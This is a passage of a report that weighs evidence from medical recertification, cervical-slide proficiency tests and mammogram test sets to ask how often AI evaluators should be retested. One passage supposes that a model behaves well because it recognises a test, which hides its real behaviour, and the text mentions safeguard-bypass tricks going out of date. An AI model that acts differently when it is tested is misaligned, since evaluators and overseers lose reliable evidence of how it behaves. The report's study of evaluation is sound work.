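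2^(−t/h)

and the average over a cycle of *T* years is

h / (T ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h)).

The table uses a half-life of 1.5 years, which is an assumption chosen for illustration, and one of five years for comparison.

| Years between exams | Average share valid, half-life 1.5 years | Share valid at the end of the cycle, half-life 1.5 years | Average share valid, half-life 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
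| 1 | 80% | 63% | 93% |
| 3 | 54% | 25% | 82% |
| 10 | 21% | 1% | 54% |

The share of knowledge that stays valid through a certification cycle depends only on the ratio of the cycle's length to the knowledge's half-life. That share is the same for a ten-year certificate in a field with a five-year half-life as for a three-year certificate in a field with a half-life of 1.5 years. On these assumptions, copying medicine's traditional ten-year cycle would leave AI evaluators with little valid knowledge for most of the decade.

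The assumptions favor the case for retesting. The parts of a real syllabus age at very different speeds. The statistics needed to compare two runs of a test will be the same in 2036, while a particular trick for getting past a safeguard may stop working with the next model. If half of the syllabus never dated and the other half had a half-life of 1.5 years, the average over a three-year cycle would be 77% instead of 54%. The benchmark figures do not fit a constant half-life either. With a half-life of 1.5 years, about 90% of benchmarks would be saturated by the age of five, far more than Akhtar and colleagues found.

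### From obsolescence to retesting

The American Board of Medical Specialties, whose member boards recertify doctors, argues for retesting in a flyer, *Continuing Certification Helps Doctors Stay Up to Date* (2023). The flyer summarizes the findings of Choudhry and colleagues, then recommends continuing certification. It says patient mortality rises 0.5% for each year since a doctor's graduation, but doesn't mention that this figure comes from a single study of heart attack patients. In the Choudhry review, three of the seven studies of patient outcomes found no effect of age or experience. The flyer also doesn't mention the 2021 review, which was published more than a year earlier and found no clear link between experience and quality.

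Even if knowledge goes out of date, an exam may not be the way to renew it. Whether retesting doctors helps their patients is a separate question with its own evidence. AI evaluators who test new models every month may not need an exam to stay current, because their work shows them some of what has changed. For instance, they can see that a benchmark is saturated when every new model gets nearly the same score.

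Other changes are easier to miss. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the evaluator sees a clean result and has no obvious reason to look further. Doctors who kept believing in lidocaine may have had the same trouble, since one patient's recovery is little evidence that a drug works. Regular work therefore probably protects evaluators' competence best where mistakes are visible. Colleagues may help where they are not. Choudhry and colleagues suggest that age could affect doctors who routinely work with others and discuss new evidence differently from those who practise in relative isolation. A specialist evaluation team that debates each new paper has less need of an exam than a consultant working alone.

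Exam questions also go out of date. If they describe the field as it was a year before the exam, and the half-life is 1.5 years, 37% of the material is already obsolete on exam day. An annual exam would then keep an average of only 50% of the syllabus valid, compared with 54% for an exam held every three years with fresh questions. A year's delay is quite plausible. The study by Li and colleagues appeared in September 2026, and the newest Anthropic model in it was Claude Opus 4.6, although Claude Fable 5 had already set its record on the Remote Labor Index by July. Examiners who waited for published research would add their own delay to that one.

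Smaller and more frequent tests would reduce the problem. Buscemi, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, report that about three quarters of American internists began recertifying in the ninth year of a ten-year cycle, which looks much more like preparing for a deadline than continuous learning. They propose replacing the ten-year exam with a short annual test on recent advances, drawn from a reading list that gains one article every two weeks. Evaluators could take a similar test, with a reading list on new attacks and newly discovered benchmark flaws. Most of the benefit might come from the reading list, which an employer could circulate without a certification scheme.

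People returning from a break are the more likely risk, because they forget some of what they knew while other parts of it become obsolete. Tatel cites a study in which trainee surgeons returning from research posts, and their supervisors, felt that the trainees' technical skills had declined. In another, military doctors returning from deployment lacked confidence in routine and acute procedures, especially those they had rarely performed while away. These impressions and confidence reports are weaker evidence than measured performance. With the assumed half-life of 1.5 years, 37% of the syllabus would become obsolete during an evaluator's year off, in addition to whatever the evaluator forgot.

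A fixed renewal date can easily miss evaluators who return after a long break. An evaluator who earns a three-year certificate in January, leaves in February and returns 18 months later is still certified, and doesn't have to sit the next exam any sooner than a colleague who has tested every major model in the meantime. A few weeks of supervised work on a current model would probably help the returning evaluator more than the exam, and could start on the first day back.

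## Does retesting doctors improve the care their patients get?

American medical boards have retested specialists for decades, but studies comparing doctors who had to recertify with doctors who didn't found no clear improvement in patients' health. The largest study did find slightly lower costs. Researchers have also looked at the separate question of whether doctors who do well on the exam give better care, and found that those with high scores do give somewhat better care.

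### From lifetime certificates to quarterly questions

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies internists, who are doctors who treat adults, and specialists in related fields such as cardiology. Its certificates used to last for life. From 1969 the board let doctors recertify voluntarily, but fewer than 10% of those eligible did so, according to *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* (Peri and Eisenberg, 2025).

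In 1990 ABIM stopped issuing lifetime certificates. New ones lasted ten years, and doctors had to renew them through a programme called maintenance of certification (MOC), which included another exam. The first renewals were due in 2000. Doctors who already had a lifetime certificate kept it, and Buscemi and colleagues report that few of them chose to take part in MOC. The exemption later let researchers compare doctors of nearly the same age, some of whom had to recertify and some of whom did not.

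Many doctors disliked the programme. When ABIM added annual fees and more frequent requirements in 2014, petitions against the changes gathered more than 22,000 signatures. That year the American Medical Association, a national doctors' organisation, recommended that the boards drop their exams and let doctors recertify through training they chose themselves.

In 2022 ABIM introduced an alternative to the ten-year exam, the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment. Doctors answer up to 30 questions each quarter and may look things up (ABIM, 2025). They get feedback straight after each answer, and ABIM passes or fails them after five years. More than 92,000 doctors now use the assessment. Of the doctors due for assessment in 2026, 85% chose it over the ten-year exam, according to ABIM.

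### What happened when recertification became compulsory

In *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2014) compared 956 internists who first certified in 1991 and had to complete the programme in 2001 with 974 who certified in 1989 and were exempt. All the patients had Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. The main outcome was hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented, such as those for complications of diabetes.

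Gray and colleagues compared how much the figures for each set of doctors' patients changed between 1999–2000 and 2002–2005, a method called difference-in-differences. Comparing the patients only after 2001 could mislead, because the two sets of doctors may always have differed a little.

| Yearly outcome | Doctors | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventable admissions per 1,000 patients | Had to recertify | 37.9 | 61.8 | 23.9 |
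| Preventable admissions per 1,000 patients | Exempt | 37.0 | 61.4 | 24.4 |
| Cost per patient | Had to recertify | $5,157 | $7,633 | $2,476 |
| Cost per patient | Exempt | $5,133 | $7,793 | $2,660 |

Admissions rose sharply in both groups, probably in part because the patients were getting older. The rise among the exempt doctors' patients, 24.4 per 1,000, shows roughly what would have happened in the other group without the requirement. The other group's admissions rose by 23.9 per 1,000, which is 0.5 less. After statistical adjustment, the estimated effect became 0.1 more admissions per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 fewer to 1.9 more. Both ends of that interval are about 3% of the later admission rate. The requirement therefore probably had no large effect on these admissions, but it could have had a small one in either direction.

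The result for costs was more favourable. The same subtraction gives $184 less growth in costs per patient, or $167 after adjustment, and the confidence interval ($63.50 to $270.50) excludes zero. The saving is 2.5% of the average cost. With about 88 patients per doctor in the sample, it comes to roughly $14,700 per doctor each year, several times what the programme costs a doctor. Doctors who had revised for the exam may have ordered fewer unnecessary tests. However, the calculation assumes that costs in the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, and the study couldn't show whether the spending avoided was wasteful.

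Gray and Vandergrift are researchers at ABIM, so they had no obvious motive to play down a benefit for patients. Their estimate covers everyone the rule applied to, including any doctors who ignored it. The estimated effect is therefore probably smaller than the effect of taking the exam, but a government or client deciding whether to require recertification needs to know the effect of the requirement.

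In *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification* (2014), Hayes, Jackson and colleagues compared 71 internists who had certificates that expire with 34 who had lifetime certificates. These doctors provided primary care to 68,213 patients at four Veterans Affairs medical centres. Hayes and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups on ten measures, such as bowel cancer screening and blood pressure control.

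Some of those comparisons were precise, such as the one for bowel cancer screening, where the odds ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.89 to 1.01, with 1 meaning no difference). Others were very uncertain. For giving aspirin after a heart attack, the interval was 0.58 to 1.68, which allows for a large effect in either direction. The doctors with lifetime certificates had also certified earlier, so with only 105 doctors it is hard to separate the effect of the certificate from that of experience. Teirstein and Cohen review the study for NBPAS, a rival certifier, in *Association Between Physician Time-Unlimited vs Time-Limited Internal Medicine Board Certification*. Teirstein concludes that it supports their position that MOC has no impact on the quality of care, but the data are too thin to support that conclusion.

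Results were also similar for a more serious outcome, state action against anaesthesiologists' licences. The American anaesthesiology board switched from lifetime to ten-year certificates in 2000. By the end of 2016, states had acted against the licences of 420 of the 9,463 anaesthesiologists who certified in the six years before the switch, and 167 of the 6,023 who certified in the six years after it. After adjusting for the earlier group's longer time in practice, and for doctors' sex and where they trained, the risk was 1.15 times as high for those with lifetime certificates (confidence interval 0.95 to 1.39), so the difference may be due to chance.

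### Doctors who pass and doctors who don't

Comparisons among doctors who all faced the same requirement give a more favourable picture. Gray returned to the internists of 1991 for *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status* (2018), which ABIM funded. Of 1,260 who were treating Medicare patients between 2009 and 2012, 786 had kept their certificates and 474 had not. Those who had kept them were more likely to give their patients recommended tests:

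| Recommended care | Certificate kept | Certificate lapsed | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar test twice a year, in diabetes | 58.4% | 54.4% | 4.2 points |
| Cholesterol test, in diabetes | 83.1% | 80.5% | 2.3 points |
| All three diabetes standards | 46.0% | 41.6% | 3.1 points |
| Cholesterol test, in heart disease | 79.4% | 77.4% | 1.7 points |
| Mammogram every two years | 72.0% | 67.8% | 4.6 points |

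The difference was significant for every measure except eye examinations for diabetic patients. The study doesn't establish whether the extra tests made patients healthier. All 1,260 doctors were subject to the requirement, so imposing it can't explain the gap between them. In the 2014 study, internists from the same year did no better on preventable admissions than their exempt colleagues.

Internists who passed the recertification exam were also less likely to face discipline from a state medical board. Among 47,971 who certified between 1990 and 2003, those who had not passed it within ten years had about twice the risk (hazard ratio 2.09). The risk fell steadily as scores rose. Furman McDonald, who led this 2018 research and is now ABIM's president, says in *Physicians Passage of MOC Exam Linked to Fewer State Disciplinary Actions* that ABIM employed all the authors.

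McDonald and colleagues also compared states that require different amounts of continuing medical education. Stricter requirements made no detectable difference to the risk of discipline (hazard ratio 1.02). This counts against the American Medical Association's proposal to replace exams with training, and against AI audit certificates that holders renew by logging hours. The evidence is not conclusive, because discipline is rare and the researchers compared state rules but did not measure how much training each doctor did or how good it was.

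Doctors who score higher on the new quarterly assessment also have better patient outcomes. ABIM's 2025 study covered more than 4,000 doctors who treat hospital patients, and more than 260,000 admissions. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores were 8% less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 admissions. They were also 5% less likely to return to hospital within seven days of going home. Gray, the corresponding author, works for ABIM.

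In July 2026 ABIM researchers reported on 25 services that rarely help patients, such as prostate cancer screening for men of 75 and over. The study covered 7,089 internists and their 898,365 patients, according to HealthDay (2026). In a year, 31.0% of patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter received at least one of these services, compared with 28.6% of patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter. The gap was largest for diagnostic and preventive tests (10.4% against 8.7%) and smallest for imaging (13.8% against 13.2%).

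ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026) discloses that three of the study's four authors work for ABIM and that the fourth, Bruce Landon of Harvard, has received consulting fees from it. ABIM calculates that if all internists matched the top scorers, 80,000 fewer Medicare patients a year would get any of the low-value services studied. This assumes that raising doctors' scores would change what they order, which Jonathan Vandergrift, the lead author, says still needs study.

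The largest review, also from 2026, covers 44 studies and more than a million doctors in several countries. In it, researchers from the University of Ottawa and the Medical Council of Canada found that stronger exam results were consistently associated with better care, including lower mortality and fewer complaints. The review is independent of ABIM, whose newsletter summarises it and calls it independently conducted, but the Medical Council of Canada runs exams for doctors itself. The review also combines licensing exams at the start of a career with later certification exams, so its conclusion isn't specific to retesting.

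The authors' employers are a reason to treat the results with caution, but not to dismiss them. In NBPAS's *MOC Journal Club* (2018), a critic of the boards writes that most of the research, including work by authors with a conflict of interest, appears honest. The critic objects mainly to how the boards use the research in their marketing.

### Why the exam can predict good care without improving it

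In the 2025 study, the deaths and readmissions occurred in the two years before the doctors started the quarterly assessment, so the assessment could not have affected those patients. The doctors already differed, and their later scores reflected some of that difference.

Archer, Lynn and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, make the same distinction for exams at the start of a medical career, separating evidence that higher scores go with better performance from evidence that introducing an exam improves performance. Of the 73 papers they reviewed, 24 contained evidence on whether such exams are valid. Scores correlated with some patient outcomes and with rates of complaints, but they found no proof that the exams had caused any improvement.

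A simple formula shows how the two kinds of evidence fit together:

benefit of a requirement = *b* × *g* + *r*

Here *b* is how much care improves when a doctor's knowledge rises by one standard deviation, *g* is the average gain in knowledge that the requirement produces, and *r* is the benefit of weak doctors stopping practice because they failed. Studies of scores give an upper estimate of *b*, because some of the link between scores and care may come from diligence or from working in a better hospital. They don't measure *g* or *r*.

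The 2025 figures allow a rough calculation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor in the top quarter scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average doctor in the bottom quarter. Dividing 4.1 deaths by 2.5 gives a *b* of about 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions per standard deviation. Suppose, for illustration, that preparing for an exam raises knowledge by a tenth of a standard deviation. There would then be 0.16 fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions, a reduction of about 0.3%, or about 42 lives over the study's 260,000 admissions. The 2014 study, with a margin of 3% either way, would miss an effect of that relative size, so its result is compatible with a small real benefit.

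The gain in knowledge may well be small. Peri and Eisenberg report the criticism that the exam encourages "binge studying", in which doctors cram material and soon forget it. Doctors who already read the journals would gain little from the exam.

The benefit from excluding weak doctors may be smaller still, because losing a certificate doesn't usually end a career. Gray's 2018 study included 474 internists who were still treating patients after their certificates had lapsed. The American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS, 2024) reviews several surveys of hospitals. In one on surgeons and other specialists, 82% of hospitals let doctors keep practising there after their certificates expired. In another, from 2018, only 40% of 850 respondents worked at hospitals that required MOC.

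Conscientiousness could explain part of the link between recertification and good care. A doctor who completes the paperwork on time may also follow up an abnormal test result. The figures for anaesthesiologists fit this. Among those with ten-year certificates, the risk of discipline was 4.6 times as high for those who did not finish the programme on time. States disciplined six of the 67 who passed the exam but missed some other requirement, and one of the 48 who met every requirement except the exam. These numbers are far too small to show whether the exam identified the risky doctors, but there is no sign in them that it did.

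McDonald and colleagues argue that knowledge matters in its own right. Internists who failed the exam were disciplined at about the same rate as those who never took it. If taking the exam were only a sign of a professional attitude, those who failed should have been disciplined less often. The result also barely changed when the researchers adjusted for supervisors' ratings of each doctor's professionalism during training. This is a good argument that the exam measures something useful, but it doesn't show that requiring doctors to take the exam makes them more knowledgeable.

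A doctor's first exam may already show much of what a later one would. In 2008, Holmboe and colleagues found that doctors with higher maintenance of certification (MOC) scores gave better care. But they also found that doctors who had taken the MOC exam performed no better than those who had not, according to a passage quoted in NBPAS's *Association Between Maintenance of Certification Examination Scores and Quality of Care*. They thought the likely reason was that both groups had similar scores on their initial exam. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) reports that high scores on the initial exam were linked to fewer deaths and readmissions, while supervisors' evaluations during training had no such link. An employer hiring an AI evaluator might likewise learn more from a good entry test than from references, and little extra from repeating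 the test every few years.

### The boards' reply

The boards' best answer to the 2014 study is that it tested an old programme. ABMS describes three periods of recertification. Before 2000, doctors took one exam every ten years. From 2000, the boards added requirements on professional conduct and improving the quality of care, but kept the exam as the main requirement. Under standards that took effect in 2024, they moved to continuous assessment with feedback. Gray and colleagues studied doctors who had to renew in 2001, when the second period had barely begun.

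This is a fair objection. A doctor who gets a quarterly question about a new drug wrong can read the explanation immediately and prescribe differently the next day, while a doctor who sits an exam once a decade may not discover the mistake for years. Quarterly questions could therefore produce a larger and longer-lasting *g*. But a null result for the old programme isn't evidence that the new one works. The 2025 and 2026 studies used scores from doctors' first year on the quarterly assessment, so they don't show whether taking part improved anyone's care.

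ABIM also has a survey of doctors, published in 2025, in which 95% of respondents said they had learned from the quarterly questions and 73% said the assessment had led them to change patient care or intend to. But ABMS argues that doctors need outside assessment because people judge their own abilities poorly, and weak performers judge theirs worst. If that is right, doctors' reports of their own improvement may be unreliable too.

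Better evidence may come soon, because the first doctors on the quarterly assessment started in 2022 and should complete their five-year cycle at the end of 2026. Researchers from the 2026 study hope to examine whether use of low-value care falls over that cycle. They will need a comparison group, because all doctors' ordering habits may change when guidelines or insurance rules change. Doctors came due for assessment in different years, so the researchers could compare those who had started with those still waiting.

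ABMS also defends recertification as a way to verify competence, saying its purpose has always been to confirm that doctors have the knowledge, skills and conduct that safe practice requires. In its own 2018 survey of 1,792 Americans, 95% thought doctors should have to show that they are up to date. On this view, a test that reliably distinguishes stronger doctors from weaker ones is useful even if nobody learns from it. The argument is reasonable, but the benefit depends on patients and hospitals acting on the results, and many hospitals don't. Doctors are much less enthusiastic than the public. In a 2016 survey of more than 4,500 doctors that ABMS cites, only 24% found MOC activities relevant to their patients, and 14% thought them worth the time and effort.

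### Britain checks doctors without an exam

Since December 2012, British doctors have needed revalidation to keep their licences. Each doctor collects evidence about their work, including training, serious incidents, complaints, and feedback from colleagues and patients, and discusses it with an appraiser every year. Usually every five years, a senior doctor recommends to the General Medical Council, the national regulator, whether to renew the licence. The process includes no standardised tests (Gutacker, Bloor and colleagues, 2019, *Does regulation increase the rate at which doctors leave practice*).

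British revalidation examines a doctor's actual work, which an exam can't do. The doctor's licence depends on it, so failing can have more serious consequences than losing an American specialty certificate. Britain is therefore a good place to see whether reviewing real work, backed by a credible threat, is enough to improve care.

*Evaluating the development of medical revalidation in England and its impact* (Archer, Bloor and colleagues, 2018), funded by the Department of Health, used English hospital records from April 2008 to December 2015 to test whether revalidation affected care. It covered six conditions and procedures, including heart attacks, strokes and hip replacements, and measured quality mainly by deaths and readmissions. Doctors had different revalidation dates, which helped the researchers separate the effect of revalidation from other changes in the health service. Death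 rates fell for all six, but revalidation made no detectable difference to care, either overall or among consultants (senior hospital doctors) who had previously performed poorly.

An effect on those measures would have been hard to find. Archer, Bloor and colleagues calculated that, with one exception, doctors and their hospitals accounted for no more than 11% of the variation in patients' outcomes. The rest came from chance and from differences between patients that the records didn't capture. Most doctors also treated too few patients with a given condition for anyone to estimate their individual performance reliably. Death rates could therefore stay the same even if revalidation improved other parts of care, such as how doctors explained treatments. The researchers also note that benefits might take longer to appear. They could not show from the evidence they had that revalidation was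 cost-effective.

The regulator commissioned its own evaluation from UMbRELLA, a group of universities and health bodies. The resulting report, *Evaluating the regulatory impact of medical revalidation* (2018), draws on records of nearly 281,000 doctors and surveys with more than 85,000 participants. Revalidation got more doctors to have annual appraisals. A significant minority said their latest appraisal had led them to change something, but the change was overwhelmingly in how much training they did or what it covered. UMbRELLA concluded that the process documents practice but "may not necessarily improve professional practice". An interim survey had more encouragingly reported that four in ten doctors had changed how they practised, but only 16% of the doctors contacted had replied, according to MDDUS's *Revalidation “starting to have an impact” says GMC* (2016). Responding to the final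 report, the regulator said these were "still early days".

Appraisal was not good at finding dangerous doctors either. Archer, Bloor and colleagues examined about 100 closed cases of concern about general practitioners. Most of the concerns came from patients' complaints, and few from appraisal or revalidation. Some interviewees wanted to keep appraisal as a confidential "safe space" and were reluctant to use it to expose problems. Investigations often uncovered further faults, which suggests that many problems go unnoticed until a patient complains.

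Revalidation may also have led some doctors to stop treating National Health Service patients. Gutacker and colleagues followed 19,334 consultants working in English hospitals in 2008–09. After adjustment for age and other factors, those awaiting their first revalidation decision stopped at 2.33 times the rate before the policy. Among those who had already passed, the rate was 1.85 times the pre-policy rate. Gutacker and colleagues had expected the rate to return to its earlier level after doctors passed, so part of the increase may have had another cause. Consultants who already planned to retire also had little reason to complete the process, which would inflate the figure for those still waiting.

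After correcting for the number of comparisons, Gutacker and colleagues found no significant difference in death rates between the patients of consultants who left and those of consultants who stayed. Revalidation therefore probably led some experienced doctors to leave the health service, but not particularly the weaker ones, whose departure might have helped patients.

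## Do practical tests work better than knowledge exams?

In a practical test, people do part of their job for an examiner. Neither the American exam nor British revalidation requires this of doctors. American laboratories give such a test each year to everyone who reads cervical smears. The British breast screening programme sends test cases to its mammogram readers twice a year, and airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators have to handle emergencies in a simulator. Where researchers have compared test scores with real work, the scores predict performance at work only weakly, and there is little evidence that a written exam would do worse. But a practical test does reveal particular mistakes that a person may also be making at work.

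### Searching for rare abnormalities

People who read cervical smears and mammograms have the job most like an AI evaluator's. They search large amounts of normal material for rare signs of danger, and a patient whose cancer they miss gets the same all-clear as a healthy one.

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix. A cytotechnologist, a technician trained to examine cells, usually reads the slide first and passes anything suspicious to a pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from cells and tissue. Some pathologists read slides without a cytotechnologist's help. Crothers, Booth and colleagues (2014) report in *False-Positive Papanicolaou (PAP) Test Rates in the College of American Pathologists* that in nine out of ten American laboratories, fewer than 0.8% of smears show high-grade changes, the kind most likely to become cancer.

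Congress ordered regular testing of the people who read Pap smears in 1988, after laboratories nicknamed "Pap mills" made life-threatening errors, according to a government guide, *Informational Supplement* (2006). National testing didn't begin until 2005, and before then only one state had a test.

eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty for Laboratories* currently requires each reader of cervical slides to score at least 90% on a two-hour, ten-slide test. Anyone who fails takes another ten-slide test within 45 days. After a second failure, the laboratory must retrain that person and recheck every cervical slide they read until they pass a 20-slide test. Anyone who fails that test too must stop reading slides immediately, and can start again only after completing at least 35 hours of formal education and passing another 20-slide test.

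Readers put each slide into one of four categories: unsatisfactory, normal, low-grade lesion, and high-grade lesion or cancer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cytology; gynecologic examinations* requires that three pathologists have agreed on the right answer and that a biopsy have confirmed any lesion. A correct answer earns ten points, and calling a high-grade lesion or cancer normal costs five. A reader who makes that mistake once and gets the other nine slides right scores 85 and fails, but one who calls a single normal slide cancerous can still pass.

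These are the failure rates on the first attempt, from CMS's *Cytology Proficiency Test Results* and CMS's *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics* (CMS is the federal agency that regulates laboratories):

| Year | Everyone | Cytotechnologists | Pathologists with a cytotechnologist | Pathologists without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9% | 7% | 10% | 33% |
| 2006 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 17% |
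| 2010 | 3% | 3% | 3% | 8% |
| 2015 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| 2020 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 11% |
| 2025 | 3% | 3% | 3% | 16% |

Readers may have improved after 2005, but the test also changed. In 2006 the College of American Pathologists began offering its own version, using slides that at least 90% of earlier readers had classified correctly, and in 2007 it withdrew slides that had performed badly. Readers also got used to the format.

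Some of the weakest slide readers probably left. The number of test-takers who were pathologists working without a cytotechnologist fell by 61% between 2005 and 2025, from 468 to 183, while the total number of test-takers fell by about a third. *Pap proficiency testing* (Crothers, Blond and Chmara, 2014) suggests that testing discouraged this group from the work. If so, the test changed who reads slides while barring few people. From 2006 to 2013, only six doctors in the College's programme failed two or three retests, and no cytotechnologists did. That could mean nearly everyone is competent, or that the test is easy to pass on a later attempt.

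The pathologists who left may not have been missing more cancers. *Gynecologic cytology proficiency testing failures* (2011) reviews 37,029 first attempts over four years. False alarms caused 64% of failures among pathologists who screened their own slides, while 76% of failures among cytotechnologists were automatic, for calling a serious lesion normal. The scoring is also stricter for pathologists, and more of those working alone would have passed under the cytotechnologists' rules. Pathologists who normally work with a cytotechnologist may see that person's marks and answers during the test, so their score partly measures a colleague's skill.

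Laboratories have made little use of proficiency test results. *The Role of Proficiency Testing in Ensuring Quality* (Tabbara, Tworek and colleagues, 2013) reports that more than 90% of laboratories took no remedial action after one or two failed tests. Practical tests are attractive mainly because they identify mistakes someone could correct, but most laboratories did nothing beyond a retest.

### Does the slide test resemble the job?

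A consortium of cytology and pathology societies criticised the programme in *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* (2006). The societies' members had to take the test, so the societies had an interest in making it less frequent and more lenient. But other evidence supports several of their objections.

The societies complained that the test isolates people who normally consult each other. Under the law, testing should take place in normal working conditions as far as practicable, yet test-takers may not discuss a slide with colleagues, and in 2006 the test made no allowance for software that points out suspicious areas. Consultation seems to reduce mistakes. Crothers, Booth and colleagues found that when whole laboratories read normal slides in an educational programme, they mistook 0.7% of them for high-grade lesions or cancer, compared with 1.2% for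 individual pathologists and 0.9% for individual cytotechnologists. The societies wanted the government to test laboratories instead, but a strong team can hide a weak member who may one day work alone.

The societies also doubted the official answers. They cited a workshop in which only 67% of readers gave the official answer for one low-grade slide, compared with 92% and 94% for two others in the same category. *Analysis of appealed cases in PT* (Lane, 2009) reports that 589 people failed the College's test in 2006 and 155 appealed. Three specialists re-examined each disputed slide without knowing the official answer, and all three had to match it for the result to stand. The College granted 45 appeals, and 43 of those people then passed. So at least 7% of the failures depended on a slide whose official answer the specialists did not all confirm, even though the College had checked every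 slide in advance.

Test conditions also affect how people read slides. Lane summarises research by Hughes and colleagues comparing how readers classified the same slides in the test and in the earlier educational programme. In the test, they were more likely to call normal slides abnormal and less likely to miss abnormal ones. Readers automatically fail if they miss a cancer, so it makes sense for them to give the more serious answer when in doubt.

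Crothers, Booth and colleagues expected to find the same defensive reading in 420,079 answers to normal slides, but their results were mixed. Readers mistook plain normal slides for high-grade lesions or cancer 1.4% of the time in the test, up from 1.0% before it. Yet the rate across all normal slides hardly changed, and it fell among pathologists. This is partly because the test contained a larger share of slides showing yeast infections, which readers seldom mistake for cancer. If readers had made mistakes on each kind of slide as often as before, the test's mix of slides would have produced a rate of roughly 0.7% to 0.8%. The actual rate was 0.9%, so there was probably a little defensive reading.

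The societies had less evidence for their request for a five-year interval. They said there was no evidence that smear readers' abilities decline within a year. It is plausible that people who read slides every day keep their skills that long, but the societies' only data were a personal communication about doctors' exam results.

The best test of the programme's value is whether scores match performance at work. *Do proficiency test results correlate with the work performance of screeners* (Keenlyside, Collins and colleagues, 1999) compared 81 screeners' scores on a ten-slide test with their accuracy at work. Specialists checked that accuracy by rereading slides from 40,245 women that the screeners had originally examined. The rank correlation was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. The correlation for a computer-based test was also 0.24, which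 suggests that examiners might not need to ship glass slides around the country.

A correlation of 0.24 means that many screeners with poor test scores work well, and many with good scores work poorly. Misses also seem to be much more common at work than in tests. In the study, 15% of high-grade lesions had been recorded as normal, but readers in the College's test called only about 1% of serious slides normal in 2006 and 2007. The periods and readers differ, but the choice of slides probably explains much of the gap, because the College selects clear examples that most readers have already got right. Readers also know that a ten-slide test contains at least one serious lesion, so they have a reason to keep looking.

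Repeated tests are more informative than a single test. In a British scheme for cervical screeners, staff from 17 laboratories took 971 tests over seven rounds and passed 96.4% of them. *Evaluation of Proficiency Testing as a Method of Assessing Competence* concludes that the tests could identify people who were consistently below standard, but that even the most competent screeners can miss an abnormal smear. It would be unfair to judge an evaluator on one missed fault, but several misses in different rounds would be a good reason to review that person's work.

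### Mammogram readers

Everyone who reads mammograms for British breast screening must take part in a scheme called PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening). Twice a year they get a new set of 60 difficult cases, according to Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*. About a third of the cases contain cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in real screening. Readers work on their usual screens and decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. The organisers locate each tumour from biopsy reports, according to *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*. They include a case as normal only if the woman's next mammogram, three years later, was also normal.

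As soon as readers finish a set, they see how their decisions compare with those of an expert panel (PERFORMS). If someone scores far below other readers, the organisers tell that person and the regional quality office, which may review the person's practice or suggest training. A low score does not automatically stop anyone from working.

The screening service also records each reader's real results, but cancers are rare, and it can take several years to collect enough of them to judge a reader, according to *Look how far we have come*. An English reader has to be the first to examine at least 1,500 mammograms a year, which would include about 12 cancers at the average detection rate. A test set lets a reader examine more cancers than that in one sitting.

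In records from 2013 to 2016 for 452 mammogram readers in England, those who found more cancers in the test also tended to find more in practice, but the correlation was only 0.18. The correlation between test and practice was 0.15 for the share of women recalled and 0.26 for the share of recalled women who had cancer.

These correlations probably understate the link, because real results depend heavily on luck. A reader who examined the minimum of 4,500 mammograms over the three years would expect to find about 35 cancers, give or take six by chance alone. If everyone had read only the minimum, chance would account for about 72% of the variation in detection rates. The correlation with readers' underlying ability to find cancer would then be

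0.18 / √(1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.34.

Many readers will have examined more than the minimum, so the true figure is probably between the two. Even 0.34 would leave most of the difference between readers unexplained.

The scheme is more useful for finding readers who may need help. Over the three years, 56 of the 452 readers scored far below the rest on at least one set. In real screening, these low scorers found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the others. For someone who is first to read 1,500 mammograms a year, the difference is about one cancer, which a second reader may still find. But a quarter of the low scorers found at least 8.2 per 1,000, more than the others' average. A very low score is a reasonable basis for reviewing a reader's work, but removing someone on that evidence alone would be a mistake. These figures may leave out some weak readers, because 124 of the 706 people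 invited declined to share their data.

In *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data*, Chen, James and colleagues (2019) likewise found that readers who detected many cancers in practice had better overall test scores than those who detected few and called back many healthy women.

It is harder to tell whether the test itself improves reading. In October 2021 the organisers offered an extra set meant to teach readers which features do not need a recall. The 317 readers who took it, as well as regular sets before and after it, recalled significantly fewer cases afterwards. That is encouraging, but the extra set was optional, the later result came from another test, and there was no comparison group. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* tracked how the real detection rates of 41 readers changed around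 their first year of using test sets. Readers who found more of the cancers in the test improved more (correlation 0.69). But everyone in that comparison had used test sets, so it can't show how much they would have improved without them.

None of these studies also gave the same readers a written exam, so they can't show which kind of test better predicts performance at work. Low scorers in PERFORMS found about 9% fewer cancers than other readers. In the American research on hospital doctors, death rates among patients of top and bottom exam scorers differed by 8%. The two figures measure different things, but they don't suggest that practical tests are much better predictors.

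### Emergencies in a simulator

Pilots and reactor operators take practical tests for a different reason. Most of their work is routine, so they may go years without facing the most serious emergencies. A simulator lets an examiner test how they handle an engine failure or a leaking pipe.

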